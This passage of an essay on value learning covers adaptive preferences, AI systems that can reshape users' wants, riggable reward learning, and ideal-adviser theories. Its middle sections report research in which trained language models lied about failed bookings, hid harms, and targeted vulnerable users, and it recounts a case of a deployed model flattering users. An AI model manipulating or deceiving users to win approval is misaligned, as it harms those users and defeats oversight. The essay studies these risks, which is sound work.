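Self-fulfilling wants pose the opposite problem, because every outcome passes the stability test. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin modelled one form of this in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), in which people compare what they get with what they expected. A plan is a personal equilibrium if someone who expects to follow it would want to follow it.

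Suppose a shopper values a pair of shoes at $60, and the price is *c*. On top of the ordinary value of what they get, they feel an unexpected gain at its full value and an unexpected loss at twice its value.

- **If the shopper expects to buy:** buying is worth 60 − *c*. Walking away brings an unexpected gain of *c* in unspent money and an unexpected loss of the shoes, so it is worth *c* − 120. Buying is at least as good when the price is $90 or less.
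- **If the shopper expects not to buy:** walking away is worth 0. Buying is worth (60 − *c*) + 60 − 2*c* = 120 − 3*c*, so walking away is at least as good when the price is $40 or more.

At any price between $40 and $90, both plans are personal equilibria. The shopper will want the shoes if they expected to buy them and won't if they didn't.

Kőszegi and Rabin suggest choosing the equilibrium that is worth most to someone who expects it. At $50, expecting to buy and then buying is worth $10, while expecting not to buy and then walking away is worth nothing, so the shopper should plan to buy. This rule resembles Bykvist's answer because it uses each plan's value to someone following it. If expecting a banana affected the banana eater the way having one does, the rule wouldn't help them. They would reject whichever result they had counted on, so neither certain plan would be a personal equilibrium.

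### Improvements that never circle back

Von Weizsäcker looks for a way to rank stable outcomes without measuring happiness under different tastes. He asks whether a person could get from one outcome to another through a series of changes, each of which they would welcome at the time, and whether they could get back in the same way.

Suppose someone goes to 4 concerts and takes 16 country walks a year, and could switch to 16 concerts and 8 walks. In this invented example, a person used to *a*₁ concerts and *a*₂ walks welcomes a change to *b*₁ concerts and *b*₂ walks if:

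*a*₁/*b*₁ + *a*₂/*b*₂ < 2

For the whole change, the sum is 4/16 + 16/8 = 2.25, so the person refuses. If they were already used to the second way of life, they would refuse to go back, because 16/4 + 8/16 = 4.5. Each way of life is therefore stable when these are the only two options.

With an intermediate step, the person can move from the first way of life to the second and welcome each change. They would welcome 8 concerts and 11 walks, since 4/8 + 16/11 is about 1.95. Once used to that, they would welcome 16 concerts and 8 walks, since 8/16 + 11/8 is about 1.88. No series of welcome changes leads back, because whenever the sum is below 2, the product of concerts and walks must rise, as it does here from 64 to 88 to 128. This gives us a reason to rank the second way of life above the first, even though people living either way prefer what they have.

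The example works because the person's preferences are what von Weizsäcker calls adaptive. Let ρ(*x*) be the tastes someone develops after living with *x* for long enough. Preferences are adaptive if, whenever the person prefers *y* to *x* with the tastes ρ(*x*), they also prefer *y* to *x* with the tastes ρ(*y*), and likewise for finding *y* at least as good as *x*. For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris after moving there. An improvement sequence is a finite series of outcomes in which the person prefers each outcome to the previous one, judging by the tastes they developed under the previous one.

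Von Weizsäcker proves that no improvement sequence returns to its start if preferences are adaptive and meet some further conditions. The theorem covers bundles of goods that come in any quantity, in a simple model where tastes catch up with consumption after one period. The conditions are:

- **Continuity:** a small enough change in the bundles or in the person's tastes doesn't overturn a strict preference.
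- **Non-satiation:** the person always prefers a bundle with more of every good they are consuming.
- **Regularity:** with two goods, take any bundle and two different sets of tastes, and draw for each the curve of bundles that are exactly as good. The two curves must either coincide or meet only at that bundle.

With more than two goods, regularity must hold in every two-dimensional slice through the origin. In addition, if the person can improve from *x* to *z* by way of *y*, some weighted average of *x* and *z* must also work as the intermediate step.

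He also proves a converse, which assumes continuity and non-satiation, that no sequence of improvements leads back to where it started, and that a person with a fixed budget eventually settles on the same purchases whatever tastes they began with. Under these assumptions, the person's preferences are adaptive, and there is a single function *V* such that the person can get from *x* to *y* by improvements exactly when *V*(*y*) > *V*(*x*). In the example, *V* could be concerts multiplied by walks. The converse also holds when tastes change continuously over time. For the original theorem, von Weizsäcker adds an assumption in that case, roughly that a person never grows less happy with a bundle by continuing to consume it.

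The conditions are important, as von Weizsäcker shows with three separate outcomes that have nothing in between:

| Outcome the person is used to | Their ranking |
|---|---|
| A | B, then A, then C |
| B | C, then B, then A |
| C | A, then C, then B |

These preferences are adaptive, because a person who moves from A to B still prefers B to A afterwards, and the same is true of moving from B to C and from C to A. Yet the person would make all three moves and end up where they started, so none of the three outcomes is stable. Adaptive preferences always produce a stable outcome when there are only two options, but a system choosing among three jobs or flats can't rely on that theorem, even if people's preferences are adaptive.

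Getting the banana reverses the banana eater's preference for it. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, calls this pattern "anti-adaptive". Someone who has it treats change as an advantage in itself, so another person could lead them through a series of changes that each feels like progress but that ends where it began. No function *V* can rank their outcomes by improvement, just as no utility function can represent circular preferences.

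Von Weizsäcker believes that human preferences are generally adaptive, citing research on habit formation that finds people who have consumed more of something tend to want more of it later. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary purchases, but weaker evidence about a single large choice such as marriage. His treatment of variety also makes the claim harder to test, because an apparent counterexample can be explained as an ordinary taste for change when viewed over a longer period.

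The converse theorem excludes some of the strongest self-fulfilling wants. If people with the same budget settle on different choices depending on the tastes they started with, von Weizsäcker expects that they will often end up with something better than the nearby alternatives but not the best available. Adaptive preferences also include what the philosopher Jon Elster called "sour grapes", where people think less of what they can't have. A person's approval of their circumstances is weak evidence that those circumstances are good if they would have approved of almost anything they got used to. Asking which improvements they would welcome gives a system somewhat better evidence, but a system that relies on the answers could also lead people step by step towards a life they now reject.

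### Wanting to be badly off

The banana eater's wants change after the servant acts. Under theories that measure well-being by how far people get what they want, a person can create a similar loop at a single moment by wanting to be badly off. Skow traces the argument to the philosopher Fred Feldman and illustrates it with numbers.

Suppose someone wants a cold beer, some salty peanuts and warm weather. They are getting little of this, so these desires contribute −6 to their well-being. They also have a desire, of strength 10, for their well-being to be negative. If that desire is satisfied, their well-being is −6 + 10 = 4, which is positive, so the desire isn't satisfied. If it is frustrated, their well-being is −6 − 10 = −16, which is negative, so the desire is satisfied. A system that measured well-being this way could not give the person any score.

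One reply is that nobody can have such a desire. Chris Heathwood, whose 2005 article Skow discusses, pointed out that a similar contradiction arises without assuming any theory of well-being. Suppose a person's only desire is that none of their desires be satisfied. That desire is satisfied only if it isn't, which is a good reason to deny that anyone could have it. A defender of desire theories could say the same about wanting to be badly off, and explain the person's behaviour by another desire, such as a wish to remain ignorant.

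Skow thinks this reply is strained. A self-loathing man in a bar may understand what well-being is and sincerely want his own to be low. Suppose he also wants peanuts with a strength of 20 and is eating some. His well-being is then 20 − 10 = 10, without contradiction. As he eats, his desire for peanuts weakens, and once it falls below 10 the contradiction appears. Anyone who accepts the reply must say that he suddenly stopped wanting to be badly off, although from his point of view only his appetite changed.

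The reply would also rule out an ordinary-looking pair of people. Suppose Ann's only desire is for Bill to be well off, and Bill's only desire is for Ann to be badly off. If Ann is well off, Bill's desire is frustrated and he is badly off, so Ann's desire is frustrated and she is badly off. If she is badly off, similar reasoning shows that she is well off. Skow also reports that Ben Bradley rejected the reply because it uses the disputed theory to decide which desires are possible, though Skow isn't sure how serious that fault is.

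Theories that count only what a person would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly may avoid the problem, since such a person might not want to be badly off. Skow grants this but thinks the usual arguments for those theories fail.

His own solution lets satisfaction come in degrees, from −1 for completely frustrated to 1 for completely satisfied. Suppose that well-being, W, can range from −20 to 20, and that the desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree −W/20. The original person's well-being must then satisfy:

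W = −6 + 10 × (−W/20)

The solution is W = −4. The desire is satisfied to degree 0.2, which adds 2 to the −6 from the other desires. The range of 20 is invented, but Skow shows that a consistent answer exists whenever satisfaction falls continuously as well-being rises. This partial satisfaction is closer to the half banana than to the coin toss, because no later event turns it into complete satisfaction or complete frustration.

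The solution implies that nobody could have a desire that is completely satisfied by any negative level of well-being and not satisfied at all by any other level, because such a desire would bring back the contradiction. Skow accepts this consequence and doubts that people can tell by reflection whether their desires have such a sharp cut-off. For readers who dislike degrees of satisfaction, he suggests keeping desires all-or-nothing and letting well-being depend partly on how close a desire is to being satisfied.

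Even if the solution works, it only measures how well off the man in the bar is, so a system would still have to decide whether to help him make his life worse.

The problem also has a self-fulfilling version, in which a person's only desire is to be well off. If their well-being is positive, the desire is satisfied, which makes their well-being positive. Negative well-being is consistent too, because it frustrates the desire. If desires can be satisfied by degrees, zero also appears to be consistent. Skow doesn't think a theory of well-being has to choose between these answers, since there may be no fact about how well off this person is. But he acknowledges that anyone who judges actions by how much well-being they produce would need a definite number.

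## When the system can change what the person wants

A value-learning system has two ways to end the conflict of the man who wants both quiet and excitement. It could search for a home that offers both, which may take a long time and may fail. Or it could spend a few evenings persuading him that he never cared much for excitement, then book the monastery. The second way is easier, and afterwards he will say that he is satisfied.

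His satisfaction is poor evidence that the change was acceptable, because the system could also have satisfied him by talking him out of wanting quiet and sending him to the city. Eating a banana can change what a person wants without anyone intending it. But a system that scores higher when users are satisfied can raise its score by changing what they want, so training may lead it to seek out such changes.

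In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then eat badly, feel content and endorse what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified by it when she made her original request.

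### A model in which the reward function changes

Researchers often describe an AI system's choices with a Markov decision process, in which one fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), in which the person's reward function can change. It has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, which include anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
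- *A*, the actions open to the system;
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* turns world state *s* and cognitive state θ into *s*′ and θ′;
- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the reward that the person would give this step when in cognitive state θ.

The system can influence the person through *T*, because an action can affect the next θ as well as the next *s*. Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing the person if it gives the person's future cognitive states different probabilities than a policy of doing nothing would. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for that objective influences the person.

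In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At each step, Bob initially assigns a reward of 10 to being left alone and −100 to seeing the material. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who assigns 100 to seeing more and −100 to being left alone. The original Bob would never want to see it, even if he had already become a conspiracy theorist, whereas the converted Bob would always want to. Although the model describes Bob completely, it doesn't determine which of these reward functions the system should follow. No policy is best by both, so Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous.

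### Eight ways to choose whose ratings count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on Bob's case and several others. In one, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but doesn't pursue it. An assistant could encourage him, but once he lives as a poet he will hate it. In another, a news reader prefers clickbait at first, but it makes them disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. In the news case, doing nothing means showing ordinary news.

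| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step as the person rates it at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | Every step as the person rates it at the end | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step, then stop | News |
| Initial reward | Every step as the person rated it at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
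| Natural shifts reward | Each step as the person would have rated it by then if the system had done nothing | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that don't influence the person | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic reward | Only the current step, as the person rates it now | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
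| Privileged reward | Every step as rated by one version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | No single total: every version must find the policy at least as good as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one version and worse for none | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Real-time reward leads the system to convert Bob because his later enthusiasm outweighs his initial objection. Over three steps, converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change. A system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change if the person's long-run average reward afterward can exceed the best average available without it.

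A system that maximizes final reward doesn't count even the first objection. After one step, Bob would rate that step at 100 if converted and 10 if not, so the system converts him at once. It encourages Derek until the last step and then stops, so that he is ambitious again when he gives the final rating and approves of the poetry. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to common forms of RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

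With initial reward, nothing the system does can alter the standard, which makes this option look safer. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way and pull him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The system can also still influence people under a fixed standard. It makes Derek a poet and keeps him one because that was his original ambition, although he then rates his life at −10 per step.

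Natural shifts reward allows for growth that would have happened anyway, but not for growth that the system could help with, and it still leads the system to make Derek a poet. A myopic system can't plan a long manipulation, but it also can't foresee that clickbait will disappoint the reader. Privileged reward works if the designers pick the right version of the person, but picking that version is the original problem. Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's CEV as a privileged reward. Even a well-chosen version can lead the system to change the person into somebody else, as Derek's ambitious self would.

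Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid harm in these three cases by doing nothing or showing ordinary news. This caution is a drawback because people use tutors and therapists partly to change. It also depends on knowing what counts as "doing nothing". For the news reader, Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of ordinary news is somewhat arbitrary.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The examples are very simple, but one simple case is enough to show that an objective can fail. They assume that the system has full information about every reward function and how the person will change, so better information would not remove the problem. They remain hopeful because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

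### One change judged three ways

Some invented ratings show the conflict more directly. Suppose a system could leave a person's life as it is or change both the life and the person:

| Who gives the rating | Unchanged life | Changed life |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 5 | 2 |
| Changed self | 1 | 9 |

If the system judges by the present self, it leaves the person alone, because the present self rates the unchanged life 5 and the changed life 2. If it judges by satisfaction at the time, it makes the change, because the changed self would rate the changed life 9, and the present self rates the unchanged life only 5. Both outcomes are stable, as they were for the person who might take up sailing, so checking whether the person approves afterwards doesn't help.

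A rule that requires both selves to agree also leaves the person alone, since the present self objects to the change. But the changed self would object just as firmly to the unchanged life, so the rule favors the unchanged life only because it is the default. The rule becomes more useful if the system can find a smaller change that the present self rates at 6 and the changed self at 3. Both selves prefer that to the unchanged life, so the system may make that change.

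When a system judges by satisfaction, its choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the person would rate each year of their unchanged life at 5. In the changed life, they would still have their old tastes for the first year and rate it at 2, then rate each later year at 9. The change scores 2 against 5 after one year, but 11 against 10 after two. A system that plans one year ahead would leave the person alone, and one that plans two years ahead would change them.

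All these totals assume that the two selves use the same scale, which is as doubtful here as it was for the banana eater's two regrets. Carroll and colleagues point out the related problem that Bob could make his objection strong enough to outweigh any number of later rewards, but the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

### Learning a goal without steering it

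A system that is still learning its goal may be able to choose an easy one. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker's goal is easy to achieve and earns a reward of 10, while the doctor's goal earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can pick the easier goal by asking the mother.

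Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that limit this. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. Let *h* be a complete history of actions and observations, and μ a possible environment. A process is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities P(*R* | μ) such that, summing over all environments:

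P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*)

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. For example, if the child knows that the parents agree on a career but not which one they favour, asking either parent reveals the same fact, so the process is both uninfluenceable and unriggable.

A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions. The child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent following the best policy for an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

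An agent may also avoid learning. In one of their simulations, both parents would have said "doctor", so the agent avoided them and walked to the banker's money. Because it had not asked, its reward function remained an even mixture of the two goals. It scored 4.9 by that mixture but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. An assistant might similarly avoid asking the woman with the alarm whether she wants to go running if her answer would make its task harder.

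An agent can still gain by influencing an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch the goal so that it earns the reward by losing instead. White and black wins remain equally likely to be its goal, so the process is unriggable, but losing deliberately is much easier than winning. Only an uninfluenceable process removes the incentive for this kind of steering.

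Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any process uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. An agent that must pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now can put an easy goal inside. It gains nothing by tampering if it must instead pursue the goal people would have put there had they never switched it on.

This protection requires designers to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and "parent", because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Armstrong's idea of refining a utility function by talking with the person would probably be riggable for this reason. A counterfactual standard also excludes anything the person learns with the system's help. And it protects only the goal, so Derek's assistant can't alter what his original ambition was, but it still changes Derek by serving that ambition.

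### What models learn from users' approval

Language models trained on user approval can learn to steer users, at least simulated ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and users tended to rate it badly when it mentioned the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which could prevent a complaint by making the user no longer want the ticket.

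Other simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of real users could be vulnerable in similar ways.

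They tested how small that minority could be in conversations that resembled therapy. Only 2% of the users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise them from details about their character and encouraged only them, while giving the other users appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language then showed no difference from the original model.

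Safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove problematic conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the trained model then more often discouraged users from booking. That influence is harder to detect, because a customer will eventually discover a false booking but may never realise that an assistant talked them out of a trip.

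Language models played all the users, so these experiments show what such training can teach a model but don't measure changes in real people's wants. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. That finding makes the general problem more credible, although misleading someone about an answer is different from changing what they want.

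OpenAI encountered a related problem in a released product when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

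Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened its main one. The company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but favourable results from comparisons with live users persuaded OpenAI to release the update that caused the problem. OpenAI's account is good evidence that training on approval can change how a model treats people, but it doesn't measure how far users' preferences changed.

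Research on people suggests that muddled wants may be especially easy to change. *Constructive Alignment* reviews experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it, most often when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. It also describes an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and overall cooperation rose. These findings don't show that assistants reshape people's values, but they give designers a reason to be careful when someone is undecided, because an assistant that pushes that person towards a first choice may create the preference it then reports having found.

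### Tests of legitimate influence

Some influence is welcome, so a system needs a way to tell it from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues show that the ratings alone can't provide one. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has more energy she will want the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her ratings are exactly the same as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. Many people would accept the nudge and object to Bob's conversion, but any formula that uses only the ratings treats both cases alike.

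A system could require the person's consent beforehand. This protects Bob, who would refuse, but it also prevents the trainer from helping Diana if the trainer has to ask while she is tired. Consent doesn't guarantee a good result either, since Derek would gladly agree to become a poet but would be miserable as one.

Asking the person afterwards whether they endorse the change gives the right answer for Derek, who regrets it, and probably for Diana. But Bob, once converted, endorses his conversion, so it passes the test. Requiring careful reflection would make the test stronger, as long as the influence had not also changed how Bob reflects or which reflective version of him the system consults.

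Requiring the earlier and later selves to agree would protect both Bob and Derek. Carroll and colleagues give an odd example where this isn't enough. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers this policy to inaction, so ParetoUD selects it. But Charlie's rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still missing his target.

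Other tests concern how the change came about. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that changes in people's values should be grounded in good information, stay within limits on manipulation and be endorsed by the person on reflection. This helps explain why Diana's case seems better than Bob's, since exercise gives her more energy while the conspiracy theories give him false beliefs. But someone can approve of a process and still end up badly. Suppose a woman chooses a news feed that shows only accurate stories and favours the kind she spends longest reading. She understands exactly how it works. She spends longest on crime reports, and after a year of them she is afraid to leave the house.

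Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people rate changes from one cognitive state to another, which their model can't yet express directly. Bob could then object to being converted as well as to the material. But these ratings would be meta-preferences, and the system might change them too. For example, once converted, Bob may regard the feed that converted him as the only honest one.

Consent has one advantage over endorsement. The system can't alter a decision someone made before they encountered it, but it can produce a later endorsement by the same means it used to change what they want. A refusal beforehand is therefore stronger evidence against an influence than approval afterwards is in its favour. But a system that treated every earlier refusal as final would hold Alice to her diet even after she had recovered and had good reason to change her mind.

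## Why one person's reflection can end in different places

Alice asked her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food, and she might later change her mind. The assistant could try to decide which request to follow by working out what she would want if she fully understood food, health and herself. Philosophers proposed this kind of standard for what is good for a person decades ago. It settles which request to follow only if every well-informed version of Alice would want the same thing.

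### Asking a better-informed self

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing a person's desires by confronting them with the relevant facts, vividly and repeatedly. He counted a desire as rational if it survived this test. For example, a student who wants to be a surgeon because of television dramas might lose the desire after repeatedly picturing real night shifts.

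Peter Railton's version accounts for the fact that a fully informed person's needs differ from the actual person's. A tourist wants a map, but a version of the tourist who knew every street would not need one. Railton therefore asks what the informed version would want the actual tourist to want, given the tourist's situation, which in this case is a map. Philosophers call such views ideal-adviser theories or full-information theories. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains the appeal of tying a person's good to their own motivations. Without that connection, it would be hard to see why anyone should take an interest in their own good.

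Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists the ideal-adviser theories of Railton and John Harsanyi among the closest forerunners of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. For a single person, Yudkowsky's version adds knowledge of facts, time to consider more arguments, and self-knowledge with some extra self-control. Someone who wants revenge might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. Self-knowledge could reveal a hidden motive, such as the hatred behind Fred's plan to kill Steve. But more self-control, the article notes, raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

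Ideally, such reflection would also remove muddle. The coffee drinker whose preferences run in a circle could notice the circle and break it by dropping any one of the three preferences. But knowing more about sugar may not show which one to drop, whereas Fred's mistake about the boxes had only one correction, because the diamond was in box B.

### The order of arguments and experiences

The woman who was undecided about meat might visit both the farm and the animal sanctuary. If she goes to the farm first, she may see the sanctuary's rescued animals as victims of bad farming. If she goes to the sanctuary first, she may see the farm as a cleaner version of the same wrong. She would learn the same facts either way, but she would use the first visit to interpret the second. Her mood when she heard an argument could have a similar effect by influencing whether she came to trust it.

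A simple model called a Pólya urn shows how one person's reflection can end in different places. Suppose someone has read one book on each side of a question. Reading one side makes them look for more of it, so the chance that their next book favours a given side equals that side's share of the books they have read so far. The shares gradually settle, and after a thousand books they hardly move. At the start, though, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

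The early books matter most. If the first new book favours side A, the expected final share for A rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the person has already read 50 books on each side, one more for A raises that share only to 51/101, or about 50.5%.

The result depends on how the person chooses books. If the chance of picking side A equals the share of books on side B, the person tends to correct any imbalance, and the shares always settle at one half. A designer who simulated someone's reflection would have to choose between such rules or follow the person's own habits.

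Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that something as trivial as a bird chirping outside the programmers' window, or a few lines from a cartoon character, might change humanity's ultimate destiny. He joked that people should blame Greg Egan for the next billion years, because Egan's novel *Diaspora* had started him thinking about extrapolated wishes.

### Experiments on order and self-deception

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether philosophers, who spend years comparing arguments, are less affected by the order in which they consider moral cases. They asked 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people from outside academia to judge hypothetical cases in varying orders. Some cases compared harming a person as a means with harming them as a side effect. Others compared actions with omissions, or equally careless people whose carelessness had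 different results.

The order influenced all three groups by similar amounts. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. The second effect is more troubling for extrapolation, because a principle adopted by accident can shape many later judgements. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers found that a short forced delay, with encouragement to consider other versions of the case, did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues did no better.

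Other experiments have tested whether people recognise their own moral views. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people a paper survey. As participants turned the pages, a hidden strip of paper reversed two of the statements they had rated but left their ratings in place. When the researchers asked them to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

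Strandberg and colleagues (2018) used a similar trick with political opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In their first experiment, 140 participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When the researchers asked again a week later, participants' opinions had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was larger among people who had been asked to give arguments for those answers, so reflection of a sort had strengthened opinions that came from the researchers' trick.

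These studies show that reflection can start from an accident of ordering, but they give much less evidence about where years of it would end. Someone with more time could learn about order effects, consider the cases in several orders and look for a view they held in every order. The philosophers are the most relevant group because their training is about as close to long reflection as any ordinary group gets, but they too were answering a short survey. A week is also a short time for an opinion to last. The experiments show that reflecting in a single order is a poor guide, but they don't show that a careful process would fail to reach the same view from most orders.

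### When a concept splits

Learning more can also undermine the concepts people use to express their wants. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes people who value warmth in the world for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing particles gives them no warm feeling, so they might decide that nothing is really warm and stop caring about warmth. They might instead recognise the motion as the warmth they always valued.

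A confused person in this position wants to end the confusion, but either decision would do that, because their values would be consistent whether they stopped caring or continued. Arbital recommends continuing to care, which it calls "rescuing the utility function". It defends this by appealing to the intuition that it is foolish to end up valuing nothing merely because valuable things turned out to have parts.

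In a harder case from Arbital, someone has always valued "heat", including both the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chili peppers. They then learn that the fire is hot because of its temperature, while the peppers contain a chemical that sets off the same nerves. These same true facts might lead them to value warmth, spice, both or neither.

One way to choose, which Arbital suggests for simpler cases, is to ask what the person would have grown up valuing if they had always known the truth. For the chili peppers, though, the answer may depend on which childhood we imagine, because a child in a cold cabin might attach the feeling to fires and a child in a busy kitchen to food.

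The same thing could happen with more serious wants. A hiker who loves "wild" moorland may learn that people kept it open for centuries by burning and grazing it. An assistant helping the hiker choose a conservation charity would need to know whether the hiker valued the open view or the absence of human control. The hiker may never have had a reason to distinguish between the two.

### Endpoints that approve of themselves

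Yudkowsky (2016) named the general pattern in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. A self-modifying AI has such a degree of freedom if one of its properties could take several values and the AI would want to keep whichever value it had.

His main example is a utility function. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and objects to them now. A machine that wants only paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about people. Both are content with their values, so better reasoning alone won't change them.

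This separates wants from ordinary errors. An AI that misunderstands general relativity will probably correct itself as it becomes more intelligent, because the error interferes with its other aims. Wanting paperclips causes no such problem by the AI's own standards. Yudkowsky extended the point to the rules an AI uses to make decisions and to its prior probabilities, which it assigns before seeing evidence.

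Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed in a comment that such properties would not fix themselves. He thought designers might not need to get them right in advance, because they could build an AI that deferred to human judgements, including the ones people would reach on reflection. This seems sensible for decision rules, on which most people have no settled view, but for a person's wants the AI would still need to know which course of reflection to defer to.

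Yudkowsky had already considered something similar for extrapolation itself in his 2004 essay. An AI under CEV would start with one definition of extrapolating a wish, then work out which definition people would prefer. He noted that different reasonable starting definitions might settle into different "self-consistent attractors", or might all lead to much the same place. The AI could survey the endpoints and look for one that stood out as best. If several were each best by their own criterion, he was content to accept any that made a nice place to live. That is reasonable for small differences, but it relies on a judgement of what is nice that comes from outside the competing endpoints.

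### Whether one adviser could know every life

Other objections concern the adviser. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued in 1994 that the full-information approach is unworkable. The trouble is with the single standpoint from which the adviser has to judge every life. Set out in steps, the objection runs roughly like this:

1. The adviser must compare all the lives a person could lead from one standpoint.
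2. To compare them fairly, the adviser must know what each life is like for the person living it.
3. What some lives are like depends on the limitations of the person living them.
4. An adviser who knows every other life no longer has those limitations, so no single standpoint will do.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, a fisherman might be happy on an island he has never left. An adviser who remembers living in Vienna and Tokyo can't experience the island as the whole world, and experiencing it that way may be much of what makes it good for the fisherman.

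A defender might reject the second step and say that a good description of the fisherman's life is enough, since we often judge that a friend's marriage is going well without having been married to the same person. But someone has to write the description, and what they emphasize could change the verdict. The adviser could instead live each life in turn, forgetting the earlier ones, and recover all the memories at the end. Each life would feel right while it lasted, but the adviser would then look back on the island with Tokyo in mind and might find the fisherman's happiness merely quaint.

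The most promising reply gives up part of the first step. An adviser could judge that the island is better for the fisherman than prison without ranking the island against a comfortable life in Vienna, just as some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say how many hairs make the difference. This reply keeps much of the theory but loses the complete ranking that would have removed muddle.

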